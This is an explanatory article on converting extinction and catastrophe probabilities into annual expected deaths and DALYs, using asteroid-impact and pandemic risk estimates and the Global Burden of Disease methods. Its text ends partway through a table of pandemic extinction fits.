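# Converting extinction probabilities into annual expected deaths and DALYs

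## Expected deaths, DALYs and the steps of the conversion

Forecasters usually express the risk of human extinction as a probability over a long period, such as a 10% chance this century. Public health researchers express the harm of diseases and injuries as annual totals of deaths or of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), a unit that combines early death with ill health. A few multiplications convert an extinction probability into these annual totals, so that it can be compared with the harm from stroke or road injuries. People have done this for asteroid strikes, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Their results differ mostly because they make different choices, often without mentioning them, about the length of the period, the number of people to count and how many years each person would otherwise have lived.

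Extinction here means the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that also covers any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. For example, a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people stayed alive, but it would not show up in a count of deaths.

### Expected deaths

The expected deaths from a hazard are the probability of each possible event times the deaths it would cause, summed over all the events. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, Peter Sandman (2016), a specialist in risk communication, compares two hazards that he first described in 1987 for the US Environmental Protection Agency. Hazard A kills 50 people a year, scattered across a whole country. Hazard B has a 10% chance of killing all 5,000 residents of a single neighbourhood within ten years. A tenth of 5,000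 is 500 expected deaths over the decade, or 50 a year, the same as Hazard A.

Hazard B's figure of 50 deaths a year is an average over a 90% chance that nobody dies during the decade and a 10% chance that 5,000 people die together, so no single year will have 50 deaths. The average is most intuitive for somebody responsible for many such neighbourhoods, such as an insurer, who could use it to set premiums. If a hundred neighbourhoods each faced an independent risk of this size, about ten would be destroyed in a decade. That would mean about 50,000 deaths, or 5,000 a year, which is 50 a year for each neighbourhood.

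There is only one humanity, so nobody can observe the long-run frequency of human extinction and check the expected deaths against it. The multiplication is still valid, but its result is only as reliable as the estimated probability used in it.

If a hazard can turn out in more than one way, its expected deaths are the sum over all the possible events. Suppose Hazard B had a 5% chance of killing all 5,000 residents in the decade and a separate 20% chance of killing 1,250 of them. Each possibility contributes 250 expected deaths, so the total is again 500. A forecast of extinction alone therefore leaves out part of a hazard's expected deaths, since a pandemic or war that could kill everyone could also kill a tenth of everyone, and probably more easily.

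Sandman devised his example to show what the average leaves out. He argues that the public would probably accept Hazard A and would certainly reject Hazard B. He calls the difference outrage, meaning how upsetting a risk is apart from how much harm it is likely to do. A sudden catastrophe provokes more outrage than deaths spread steadily over time. He also thinks people are bad at keeping in mind that something is both terrible and very unlikely. They either focus on how terrible it is and overreact, or focus on how unlikely it is and dismiss it, treating a small enough probability as zero.

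Expected deaths are the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill, so they account for both its size and its improbability. This measure counts 5,000 deaths in one place as exactly a hundred times as bad as 50 scattered deaths. If the end of a community or species is a further loss beyond the individual deaths, the expected figure understates the total loss.

### DALYs and the Global Burden of Disease study

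A death count gives a child of three and a woman of eighty the same weight. DALYs do not. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life, and the total for any cause is the sum of two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost (YLL) + years lived with disability (YLD)

Years of life lost (YLL) are deaths multiplied by the remaining years of life that a chosen life table gives for the age at death. If the table gave 60 remaining years at age 30 and 10 at age 80, a death at 30 would add 60 YLL and a death at 80 would add 10. Years lived with disability (YLD) are the time spent in ill health multiplied by a severity weight, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. Someone who spends ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 accumulates 2 YLD. DALYs are the sum of YLL and YLD, so these three people account for 72 DALYs, 60 of them from the death at 30.

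Sandman's two hazards have the same expected deaths but differ in years of life lost (YLL). If the 50 people whom Hazard A kills each year are mostly around 80, they lose about 500 years of life between them. Hazard B would kill a whole neighbourhood, including schoolchildren. If its residents had 40 years left on average, its 50 expected deaths a year would amount to 2,000 YLL, four times as many. Like Hazard B, extinction would kill people of all ages, whereas most diseases kill people late in life.

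The standard source of DALY figures is the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which estimates deaths and DALYs by cause worldwide. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington coordinates the study, with more than 14,000 collaborators in over 160 countries and territories. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), funded by the Gates Foundation and Bloomberg Philanthropies, reports the GBD 2023 estimates for 204 countries and territories for every year from 1990 to 2023. It estimates the world's total burden in 2023 at 2.80 billion DALYs (95% uncertainty interval 2.57 to 3.08 billion). Each new GBD round re-estimates the whole series and replaces the earlier one, so figures from different rounds should not be compared.

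Two details of the GBD method affect which figures a converted extinction forecast can be compared with. The GBD study calculates YLD from prevalence, the number of people who have a condition in a given year, so the person with the ten-year condition adds 0.2 to each of ten annual totals. It counts all the years lost to a death in the year of that death, so the person who dies at 30 adds 60 years to a single annual total. An annual DALY figure therefore combines that year's illness with the future years lost to that year's deaths. For extinction, nearly the whole figure would be future years lost.

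When a person has several conditions at once, the collaborators multiply the fractions of full health that each condition would leave. Two conditions with disability weights of 0.2 and 0.3 therefore leave 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of full health, a loss of 0.44 rather than 0.5. This method prevents anyone from losing more than one year of health per year lived. It matters little for extinction, because people who die quickly accumulate almost no years of disability, so the DALYs from extinction very nearly equal its YLL.

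The conversion therefore depends heavily on the life table. To calculate YLL, the GBD uses a reference life table, which gives an ideal number of remaining years at each age. IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2019 (GBD 2019) Reference Life Table* is based on the lowest death rates observed at each age, by location and sex, in any place that had more than 5 million people in 2016. No actual population has all those rates at once. The GBD applies the same table everywhere so that a death at 30 counts as the same number of years lost in Chad as in Japan. If it used each country's own death rates, a country where people die young would lose fewer years with each death, and its bad health would make its burden look smaller.

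The alternative is a period life table, which researchers compute from a population's current death rates. It gives fewer remaining years at each age because those rates are higher than the ideal. A period table suits estimates of how much longer the victims would have lived under present conditions, but the resulting DALYs are not directly comparable with the GBD's figures for diseases, which are based on a different life table.

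Before its 2010 round, the GBD calculated DALYs by discounting future years at 3% a year and giving a year of young adult life more weight than a year of infancy or old age. It dropped both practices in that round. With 3% discounting alone, the 60 years lost in a death at 30 count as about 28, and the 10 years lost in a death at 80 count as about 9, so the younger death adds about three times as many DALYs as the older one instead of six times as many. An extinction estimate that discounts future years would therefore be much lower than one that follows current GBD practice, even with the same probability and number of deaths.

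### From a century's probability to a year's burden

The full conversion is a chain. It begins with a cumulative probability, the chance that an event happens at least once within a stated period, and turns that into an annual probability, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Then:

expected deaths per year = annual probability × population × share killed

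expected DALYs per year = expected deaths per year × average years lost per death

The reference case is a 10% probability of extinction over 100 years in a world of 8.3 billion people. The 10% is a round number chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not an estimate of the risk. Ten per cent of 8.3 billion is 830 million expected deaths over the century, an average of 8.3 million a year. Expected deaths scale in proportion to the probability, so 1% gives 830,000 a year and 0.1% gives 83,000.

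The cumulative probability depends on the event and period that the forecast covers. The same forecaster may give different probabilities for "extinction" and "existential catastrophe", and only extinction implies a definite death toll. The period is also easy to misread. A forecaster who says in late 2026 that there is a 10% chance "this century" may mean the 74 years to the end of 2100. Spreading that 10% over 74 years instead of 100 gives 11.2 million expected deaths a year, about a third more than the reference case.

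An annual probability depends on an assumption about when the risk falls. Dividing a 10% risk over a century by 100 gives 0.1% a year. If the risk is constant for every year that humanity survives, the annual probability is about 0.105%, and expected deaths in the first year are about 8.7 million. Concentrating the risk in time makes a much larger difference. If the whole 10% fell within the next 20 years, expected deaths would average 41.5 million a year over that period and zero over the following 80 years. The century's total would be the same, but a ranking of this year's causes of death would look very different.

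Population seems to be the only step in the conversion that rests on fact. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which reprints the UN's annual series from *World Population Prospects 2024*, puts the world at 8,300,678,395 people on 1 July 2026. The UN still presents the 2024 edition as its flagship. The next revision was due in July 2026 but has slipped to 2027, according to *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026), a page by The Overpopulation Project, a campaign group. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) independently projects 8.2 billion for the same month. The difference of 100 million people changes the reference case by 100,000 expected deaths a year, or a little over 1%, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty in any extinction forecast.

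The figure of 8.3 billion is sound for today, but an extinction in 2090 would kill the people alive in 2090. The UN projects a population of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and about 10.2 billion at the end of the century. An estimate that counts everyone alive at the time of the catastrophe should use these larger numbers for later decades. If it counts only people alive now, it should use a figure below 8.3 billion for those decades, since most of today's adults will have died of something else by 2090.

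The share of people killed is 1 by definition for extinction, but it has to be estimated for any lesser event, and forecasts of "catastrophe" often don't specify it. An event that killed a tenth of humanity, at the same 10% probability, would cause 830,000 expected deaths a year. It would also leave survivors, many of them perhaps injured, sick or hungry, whose years lived with disability would count toward the DALY total. If a forecaster gives a single probability for all outcomes above some threshold, the reader has to guess how far above it they would fall.

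The last step uses the average years lost per death, which depends on the ages of the people who die and on the life table. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths worldwide to occur at 80 or above by the late 2050s, compared with 17% in 1995. As ordinary deaths shift to older ages, each accounts for fewer lost years, so the average loss per death from an extinction that killed people of every age would be larger by comparison. In the reference case, each additional year of average loss adds 8.3 million DALYs to the annual burden. Two life tables that put the average loss ten years apart would therefore produce estimates that differ by 83 million DALYs, close to the 90.2 million that the GBD 2023 collaborators attribute to diabetes.

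## Asteroid impacts and the figure of 91 deaths a year

*Defending Planet Earth* (US National Research Council, 2010) estimates that asteroids kill an average of 91 people a year, although no impact in recorded history has caused significant loss of life. The 91 are expected deaths, like the 50 a year from Sandman's Hazard B. The figure is the sum of the expected deaths from each size of asteroid, because an asteroid might kill nobody, the population of a city or everyone.

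### Adding up the sizes

Large asteroids do far more harm than small ones but hit the Earth far less often. The committee estimated that, on average, an asteroid 25 metres wide hits roughly every 200 years, one of 50 metres every 2,000 years, one of 140 metres every 30,000 years, one of 1 km every 700,000 years, and one of 10 km, the size of the one that probably wiped out the dinosaurs, every 100 million years. Astronomers get these intervals by estimating how many asteroids there are and how often a typical one would strike. In 2010 they estimated that about 940 asteroids wider than 1 km had orbits near the Earth's, each with a chance of about 1.6 in a billion of hitting it in a given year. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 1.5 in a million a year, or one impact every 665,000 years, which is close to the committee's rounded figure of 700,000.

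The number of deaths per impact is much less certain. For smaller asteroids, researchers simulate many impacts at random places on the globe and count the people in each damaged area. Three quarters of the simulated impacts kill nobody, because they happen over oceans or uninhabited land. A large enough asteroid would kill people everywhere, by starting fires and throwing up debris that cools the climate and ruins harvests.

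Nobody knows how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe. The modelling available in 2010 suggested a diameter of 2 to 3 km, but the committee kept the cautious assumption of an earlier NASA study that any asteroid wider than 1.5 km would do so. In the committee's model, an impact at this threshold kills 10% of the world's population, and the share rises with size to 100% for asteroids wider than 10 km.

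Alan Harris of the Space Science Institute, who made the calculation, multiplied the deaths per impact in each size class by the frequency of such impacts and added the results. A simplified version of one class shows the arithmetic. Suppose that an asteroid hits once every 700,000 years and kills 10% of the 6.8 billion people alive in 2010:

680 million deaths ÷ 700,000 years ≈ 970 expected deaths a year

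This somewhat overstates the deaths from this size class, because the 700,000-year interval is for 1 km asteroids, while the model's 10% losses begin at 1.5 km, and asteroids that large hit less often. Harris's own total for asteroids of all sizes, before any systematic search for them, was over 1,000 deaths a year.

Extinction contributes little to this total. One 10 km impact every 100 million years, killing all 6.8 billion people, adds only 68 expected deaths a year. Smaller catastrophes cause far more deaths a year on average because they are much more frequent. Stokes, Barbee and colleagues updated the calculation for NASA in *Report of the Near-Earth Object Science Definition Team* (2017) and found the same pattern in a larger total of about 2,500 casualties a year. Global effects on the climate cause about 2,435 of these, including about 1,740 from asteroids 1 to 2 km wide and only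 510 from asteroids 2 to 10 km wide. An extinction forecast would therefore miss most of the expected deaths from asteroids, and the same may be true of disease outbreaks and AI.

### How discovery lowered the total

By 2010, expected deaths had fallen from over 1,000 a year to 91, mainly because astronomers had searched for dangerous asteroids. The US Congress had set a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 1 km wide by 2008, and the resulting Spaceguard Survey had found nearly 85% of them. None of those found had a significant chance of hitting the Earth within a century. In the simplified example, only the undiscovered 15% still contribute to the risk, so the 970 expected deaths fall to about 146. Harris used rounder numbers in Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes*. Impacts that kill a billion people about once in a million years cause an average of 1,000 deaths a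 year, and finding the objects that account for 90% of the risk leaves about 100.

Apart from some small forces, gravity fixes an asteroid's path, so the committee pointed out that its probability of hitting the Earth in a given period is really either 1 or 0. The figure of one impact in 700,000 years describes what astronomers expect when they don't know the orbits. Once they have found an asteroid and calculated its path, they remove it from the pool of unknown objects. The committee called the risk from the remaining objects the residual risk. The search doesn't change any asteroid's path, and the committee compared it to looking both ways before crossing a street, which has no effect on the cars.

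The search could also have raised the estimate. If astronomers had found a 1 km asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2060, the simplified example would give 680 million expected deaths for that year, unless somebody could deflect it. Before the search, the figure of 970 deaths a year was an average over that possibility and the much more likely one that astronomers would find nothing dangerous. A survey saves lives only if it finds a dangerous asteroid early enough for people to deflect it or get out of its way, so the fall to 91 doesn't mean that telescopes save about 900 lives a year.

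The same thing happens with single asteroids. The estimated chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth passed 1% on 27 January 2025, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the United Nations, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The asteroid is about 60 metres wide. In the model that Stokes and colleagues used, an asteroid of that size causes about 560 casualties on average when it hits a random place, so a 1% chance amounted to five to six expected deaths. That number is now zero, because positions measured with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 rule out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years (Farnocchia, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, 2026).

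The European Space Agency keeps a list of every known object with any chance of hitting Earth. Its *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) gives the total as 2,221, out of more than 43,000 known near-Earth asteroids. One of them, 2026 WM3, joined the list in late November with a possible impact in 2045, and the probability of that impact had begun to fall by the end of the month.

### Changes in the model

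The total also changes when researchers revise their assumptions. GiveWell (2013), a charity evaluator considering asteroid detection as a cause for donors, traced the estimates over time. An early figure of about 3,000 deaths a year fell to about 1,000 when researchers lowered their estimate of the number of large asteroids and raised the minimum size at which they expected global effects. In 2003, NASA projected that the figure would fall to about 150 by 2008, after most of the large asteroids had been found. The next estimate was 91, followed by 64 in an unpublished 2012 presentation, with a projected fall to 33 by 2030.

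In 2017, Stokes and colleagues estimated the risk from asteroids that would still be undiscovered in 2023 at about 180 casualties a year, twice the 2010 figure, even though astronomers would have found many more asteroids by then. *Ensemble Risk Assessment in Support of the 2016 NEO Science Definition Team* (Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues, 2017) attributes 170 of the 180 to global effects, 10 to impacts on land and less than 1 to impacts at sea. Harris had attributed only about half of his 91 to asteroids wider than 1 km.

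Most of the difference comes from the threshold size for global effects. The 2017 model allows for asteroids that are unusually dense or fast, which carry more energy than others of the same width. Half of its 1 km asteroids cause some global effects, whereas the 2010 model has none below 1.5 km. The lower threshold includes more asteroids, and smaller ones are less likely to have been discovered. The 2017 model is milder for the largest asteroids, with a 10 km impact causing 4.8 billion casualties on average rather than killing everyone.

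The share of asteroids already discovered is partly an estimate, because it depends on how many remain unseen. In 2017, Universe Today reported that corrections to the count had raised the discovered share of large asteroids from 89% to 96% and cut the number still to find from 106 to 37. That would reduce the expected deaths from large asteroids by about two thirds without any new discoveries. A year later, NASA officials put the share at 95%, according to The Planetary Society's *New report explores threat from near-Earth asteroids* (2018). At 95%, the simplified example gives about 49 deaths a year.

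Finding more objects can't bring the total to zero, because no proposed survey could catalogue all the long-period comets, which take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun. The 2010 committee thought these comets made up less than 1% of the original risk, or perhaps ten deaths a year. Their share of the remaining risk grows as astronomers find asteroids and rule out impacts.

### Asteroids in a table of ordinary causes

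The committee compared its figure of 91 deaths a year with annual deaths from other causes, using the data available at the time. The last column summarises the committee's note on where each number comes from.

| Cause | Expected deaths per year, worldwide | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Shark attacks | 3–7 | Extrapolation from reported deaths |
| Asteroids | 91 | Model of impacts and their effects |
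| Earthquakes | 36,000 | Extrapolation from reported deaths |
| Malaria | 1,000,000 | Inference about causes of death |
| Traffic accidents | 1,200,000 | Extrapolation from reported deaths |
| Air pollution | 2,000,000 | Not covered in the note |
| HIV/AIDS | 2,100,000 | Extrapolation from reported deaths |
| Tobacco | 5,000,000 | Inference about causes of death |

According to a warning in the note, the entries are "of various types". People have counted deaths from sharks, and next year's number will probably be similar. Asteroid deaths will be zero in most years, large in relatively few, and enormous in only an extremely few over a billion years. Tobacco and air pollution differ in another way. They are risk factors rather than diseases or injuries, so the death of someone who smoked in a polluted city could count under both.

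Despite the warning, the table is useful for comparing orders of magnitude. Asteroids would have to be about 400 times as dangerous as the committee thought to match earthquakes, and no plausible change in the threshold would make them so. The asteroid figure can also be converted into an extinction probability. In a world of 6.8 billion people, a 1.3 in a million chance of extinction per century would produce 91 expected deaths a year. The reference case of a 10% chance is about 75,000 times as high.

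### The dispute over climate change

An earlier draft of the table included the World Health Organization's estimate of 150,000 deaths a year from climate change, but the steering committee removed it. Mark Boslough, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories and a member of one of the report's panels, objected in *Minority Opinion* (2010), an appendix to the same report. According to Boslough, the committee said that a debate about climate change might distract from the subject and that climate deaths were irrelevant to asteroids. He thought it wrong to remove data to avoid controversy. He also argued that climate change was more relevant than anything else in the table, since a large asteroid would kill mostly by changing the climate. He added that both hazards could be abrupt and global, and that both threatened people regardless of how they lived.

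The published note gives a different reason, that the committee did not think a reliable estimate was available, "among other reasons". Irwin Shapiro, who chaired the committee, told Scientific American that he had worried about mixing actual statistics with assumptions, some less reliable than others. Michael A'Hearn, a panel member, said there were doubts about predictions of climate deaths, and confirmed that some members had feared a distraction. He would have preferred a shorter table of only discrete events with identifiable deaths. Boslough answered that asteroid impacts would not qualify either, because most victims of a large impact would die of starvation, exposure or violence, and their death certificates would not mention an asteroid.

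Boslough is right. Counting only identifiable deaths would remove the asteroid entry before almost any other, because the deaths it counts are hypothetical. Uncertainty about the climate figure justified a footnote, and the asteroid figure needed one just as much.

He also considered 91 an upper bound, because it assumed a catastrophe threshold of 1.5 km when the best estimate was 3 km. Harris thought that about 30 asteroids wider than 1.5 km were still undiscovered. If each has a 1.6 in a billion chance of hitting Earth in a given year and would kill at least 680 million people, together they account for at least 33 of the 91 deaths a year. With a 3 km threshold, those deaths fall to nearly zero, since Harris believed that astronomers had already found every asteroid that large. Boslough concluded that the best estimate of the chance of an asteroid catastrophe this century was zero, though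 this excludes long-period comets.

Unlike the 91 asteroid deaths, the 150,000 climate deaths include no chance of a future catastrophe, which is why Boslough called the climate figure a lower bound. The WHO estimated deaths already happening in 2000 from a few effects of climate change: malaria, malnutrition, diarrhoeal disease and floods. Boslough cited conference presentations from 2009 that gave a 2% chance of a climate catastrophe this century if it took 8°C of warming to cause one, and over 20% if it took 4°C. He didn't convert these chances into deaths, but the method that produced the 91 can be applied to them. If such a catastrophe killed 10% of humanity, as in the asteroid model, a 2% chance over the 90 years then left in the century would mean about 150,000 expected deaths a year, roughly doubling the climate entry. A 20% chance would add about 1.5 million a year. These figures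 depend on an assumed death toll and two early forecasts.

### Lifetime odds instead of an average

*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) charts probability and deadliness on separate scales instead of multiplying probability by deaths. One scale shows the chance that an event happens within an average lifetime of 71 years, and the other shows the chance that it kills a person if it happens. They argue that an average hides the difference between the many asteroids that could do local damage and the few that could do global damage.

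To estimate the chance of an impact, six undergraduates simulated the orbits of five million asteroids over 150 years. Three hit the Earth, or 4 in a billion per asteroid per year. The researchers multiplied this by an estimated 22,800 real asteroids wider than 140 metres and got an annual probability of 9.1 in 100,000, or one impact every 11,000 years. The result is rough because it rests on only three impacts; two would have given 6 in 100,000 and four would have given 12 in 100,000. The figure also includes asteroids that astronomers have already found and ruled out as threats. Nugent and colleagues note that leaving these out would reduce it by 38% to 55%.

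An annual probability of 9.1 in 100,000 comes to about 0.65%, or 1 in 155, over 71 years. If an impact happens, the chance of death could be anything from zero, for a small asteroid that falls in a remote ocean, to certainty, for one large enough to kill everyone. The chart shows this range as a very long error bar, so readers can see the uncertainty that the single number 91 doesn't show. But they can't use the chart to rank asteroids against other causes of death, because it doesn't show how likely each part of the bar is.

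Nugent and colleagues find that an asteroid impact somewhere on Earth is more likely than a given person being struck by lightning. From their figures, an American's lifetime chance of being struck is about 1 in 16,000, roughly a hundredth of the chance of an impact. They say that they are comparing a planetary event with individual ones to show how likely people are to see an impact in their lifetimes. However, a person is more likely to be killed by lightning than by an asteroid impact. Lightning kills about 28 Americans a year out of 320 million, or 1 in 160,000 over a lifetime. At 91 deaths a year among 6.8 billion people, the lifetime chance of dying in an asteroid impact is about 1 in a million.

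## Pandemics as an expected entry beside observed deaths

The asteroid estimates are based on disasters that nobody has recorded. Pandemics happen several times a century, so researchers can base estimates of expected deaths partly on history. The GBD also counts the actual deaths when a pandemic happens. A table of causes of death can therefore list observed pandemic deaths, expected pandemic deaths, or, by mistake, both.

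### The exceedance curve

Insurers describe rare disasters with an exceedance curve, which gives the annual chance of an event that kills at least a given number of people. The curve falls as that number rises, because small outbreaks are much more common than large ones. The area under the curve equals the expected deaths per year.

Suppose that only three pandemics are possible, and that no year has more than one. The first kills 1 million people and has a 4% chance of starting in any year. The second kills 10 million and has a 1% chance, and the third kills 100 million and has a 0.1% chance. Multiplying each toll by its probability gives 40,000, 100,000 and 100,000, or 240,000 expected deaths a year. The exceedance curve gives the same total in horizontal strips:

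| Deaths | Chance of exactly this toll | Chance of at least this toll | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4% | 5.1% | first 1 million × 5.1% = 51,000 |
| 10 million | 1% | 1.1% | next 9 million × 1.1% = 99,000 |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 0.1% | next 90 million × 0.1% = 90,000 |

The first million deaths occur in all three pandemics, so they have a 5.1% chance of happening. The next 9 million occur only in the two larger pandemics, and the last 90 million only in the largest. A common mistake is to multiply each pandemic's full toll by the chance of at least that toll, then add the results. Here that would give 261,000 expected deaths, which is too high because it counts some of the probability more than once.

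### 720,000 deaths a year from influenza

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), in *Pandemic risk*, used an exceedance curve to estimate that influenza pandemics cause about 720,000 expected deaths a year. Their working paper, *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk* (2016), explains the method, which splits pandemics into two classes at a death rate of 10 per 10,000 people, or about 7 million deaths at the 2015 world population.

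For the milder class, they relied on history. They found six such pandemics since 1700 with substantial death tolls, each killing 3 to 8 people in 10,000. They assumed a 2% annual chance and a lower average toll of 2.5 per 10,000, which gives about 37,000 expected deaths a year. For the severe class, the only historical example was the influenza of 1918, which killed 20 to 50 million people, so they fitted a curve for the United States to the results of an insurance industry model. They then scaled it up for poorer countries, where influenza kills a larger share of the population. This gave a 1.6% annual chance of a severe pandemic, with an average toll of 58 per 10,000, or about 43 million people. The product is about 680,000 expected deaths a year.

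Severe pandemics therefore account for about 95% of both the expected deaths and the expected cost, which Fan and colleagues calculated by putting a money value on the risk of death. These results depend on the shape of the curve where there is almost no data. The fitted curve has a fat tail, so the probability falls slowly as the death toll rises. It implies that a pandemic with perhaps 100 million deaths happens once in 875 years on average, close to the insurance model's 1,000 years. An exponential curve with the same expected deaths from severe pandemics would imply once in 27 million years.

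The 680,000 is probably too low even on these assumptions, because Fan and colleagues measured only the area to the right of the severe threshold, which they set at 4 deaths per 10,000 for the United States. In the three-pandemic example, the area to the right of 10 million is 90,000, but the largest pandemic contributes 100,000. The missing 10,000 are its first 10 million deaths multiplied by 0.1%. Adding the equivalent deaths to the influenza estimate raises it by about a third, to about 920,000 deaths a year from severe pandemics and about 960,000 in total. That is still within the range of 430,000 to 1 million that they considered reasonable.

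### 2.5 million deaths a year from simulated pandemics

*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a 2023 working paper by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues that later became a World Bank chapter, gives a larger estimate of 2.5 million expected deaths a year from respiratory pandemics. Influenza causes 1.6 million of these and new coronaviruses 890,000. Viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola add only 26,000 a year.

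There have been too few large pandemics to estimate from history how often they happen, so the researchers simulated millions of outbreaks. For each one, they drew the pathogen's properties from probability distributions and modelled its spread through the world's population, accounting for travel, medical technology, preparedness and measures to stop transmission. The result is a catalogue of 100,000 simulated versions of next year.

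In this catalogue, the annual chance of a pandemic that kills at least 1 million people is 6.3%. It is 4.2% for 10 million, 2.6% for 25 million and 0.6% for 100 million. Adding up strips as before gives about 1.3 million expected deaths a year from these four points. The rest of the 2.5 million comes from the parts of the curve between the points and beyond 100 million.

Hardly any year would have close to the average of 2.5 million deaths. In nine years out of ten, according to the catalogue, no respiratory outbreak starts that kills more than about 1,400 people. The Center for Global Development, a think tank that co-published the working paper, acknowledges that the average may therefore seem too high. Half of the simulated outbreaks kill an average of 120 people. The 1.4% that kill more than 50 million people account for 68% of all the simulated deaths.

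Madhav and colleagues put the annual chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3%, or once every 33 to 50 years on average. They conclude that the chance of another on that scale within 25 years is roughly even. The 2–3% estimate seems slightly low, because on their own curve it corresponds to a pandemic with about 20 to 35 million deaths. They suggest that COVID-19 directly killed 11 to 12 million people in 2020 and 2021, while IHME's *Global Burden of Disease 2023* (2025) gives 18 million from 2019 to 2023. For a pandemic at least as deadly as either estimate, the curve gives an annual chance of roughly 3–4%.

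### Why the two estimates differ

Part of the gap between 720,000 and 2.5 million arises because Fan and colleagues left out coronaviruses. But influenza alone causes 1.6 million expected deaths in the newer estimate, more than twice as many as in the older one. Population growth explains little of this increase, since the two studies assumed populations of 7.35 and 7.8 billion.

Most of the difference comes from the estimated frequency of large pandemics. Fan and colleagues gave pandemics with more than about 7 million deaths a 1.6% annual chance. In the simulated catalogue, influenza and coronavirus pandemics with more than 8 million deaths have a combined annual chance of 4.5%. The average toll of these large pandemics is also higher in the catalogue, at about 53 million deaths instead of 43 million. Smaller pandemics add little in either study, with 37,000 deaths a year in one and 77,000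 in the other. The newer model also corrects for deaths that countries failed to report.

The two estimates are not independent. Dean Jamison co-wrote both, and Fan and colleagues took some of their figures from a 2013 insurance model that Madhav had described. The increase is therefore better understood as a revision than as a disagreement between rival groups.

Madhav and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. It excludes laboratory accidents, deliberate releases and pathogens unknown to science, as well as the deaths that continue after a new disease becomes permanently established. It also provides almost no information about extinction. The catalogue's once-in-1,000-years pandemic kills 220 million people, less than 3% of the world's population. An extinction with an annual chance of 1 in 100,000 would add 83,000 expected deaths a year in a world of 8.3 billion people, but it would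 appear only about once in the whole catalogue, if the model could produce one at all.

### A pandemic entry in DALYs

A 2016 blog post, *Potential Additions to the Global Burden of Disease Study*, added pandemics to a chart of GBD causes. Its author, who had no background in public health, called the estimate very rough and published the code. The calculation has three inputs:

3% a year × 62 million deaths × 49.58 years lost per death ≈ 92.2 million DALYs a year

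That put pandemics above neglected tropical diseases and malaria (90.7 million) and below unintentional injuries (105.9 million) in the GBD's 2013 figures. The pandemic figure consists entirely of YLL, so it excludes illness among survivors.

The first two inputs are inconsistent. The 3% comes from counting three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century (1918, 1957 and 1968), while the 62 million is an estimate based on 1918 alone. The calculation therefore treats all three as being as deadly as 1918. Fan and colleagues put the death tolls of 1957 and 1968 at only 1 to 2 million each, or about 2 to 4 million when scaled to the 2013 population.

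A more consistent calculation would use a 1% chance of 62 million deaths and a 2% chance of about 3 million. That gives 680,000 expected deaths a year, close to Fan and colleagues' total, and about 34 million DALYs. Pandemics would then rank below cirrhosis, which accounts for 36.9 million DALYs.

The third input, 49.58 years, is the remaining life expectancy at age 37 in the GBD life table of the time. The blogger took that age from a study of the 2009 influenza pandemic, which may be a poor guide to other pandemics. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 mostly killed young children and old people, while the 1918 pandemic killed an unusual number of young adults.

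Madhav and colleagues give expected deaths by age, so the calculation can be redone without assuming a single age of death. Of the 2.5 million deaths they expect a year, about 710,000 are among people aged 20 to 39 and about 840,000 among people aged 60 or over. Multiplying the deaths in each age group by the blogger's figure for remaining years of life at the middle of that group gives about 103 million YLL, or 42 years per death. The blogger's estimate of 92 million is close mainly by luck, because it overstated how often a pandemic like that of 1918 happens. This roughly offset the newer model's inclusion of coronaviruses and more frequent large pandemics.

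### Expected deaths from historical averages and fitted tails

Vasco Grilo's Effective Altruism Forum post *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* uses historical records instead of simulations. Grilo took a dataset of epidemics since 1500, spread each one's deaths evenly over its duration, and adjusted for underreporting. From 1900 to 2023, epidemics killed an average of about 0.029% of humanity a year. At that rate, expected deaths for the 2021 population are 2.28 million a year.

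He charted this figure beside the ten leading actual causes of death in 2021, where it would rank sixth. Expected deaths from conflicts, at 3.83 million a year, would rank fifth. His calculation for conflicts mistakenly repeats the numbers for epidemics, so readers can't check the conflict figure from the post.

Grilo's figure of 2.28 million deaths a year is close to Madhav and colleagues' total, but it depends heavily on the starting year. He estimates that epidemics have killed an average of 0.236% of humanity a year since 1500. At the 2021 population, that would be almost 19 million deaths a year, about eight times as many. He preferred to start in 1900 because he thought earlier years were of little use for estimating today's risk.

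For extinction, he had to extend the record far beyond anything that has happened. He fitted Pareto distributions, in which the chance of exceeding a toll falls as a fixed power of the toll:

chance of exceeding x = (minimum ÷ x)^tail index

Here x is the share of humanity killed in a year, and a higher tail index means that extreme events are rarer. Grilo treated the probability that x exceeds 100% as the annual probability of extinction. He repeated the fit many times, each time including only years above some level of severity. The last column below shows some of his results as expected deaths in a world of 8.3 billion people.

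| Least deadly year included (share of humanity killed) | Annual probability of extinction | Expected deaths per year from extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.202% | 0.0206% | 1.7 million |
| 1.31% | 0.0823% | 6.8 million |
| 7.30% (six years) | 0.0000976% | 8,100 |
| 7.39% (three years) | 0.00107% | 89,000 |
| 10.1% (two years) | 1.46 × 10⁻³⁴ | practically zero |

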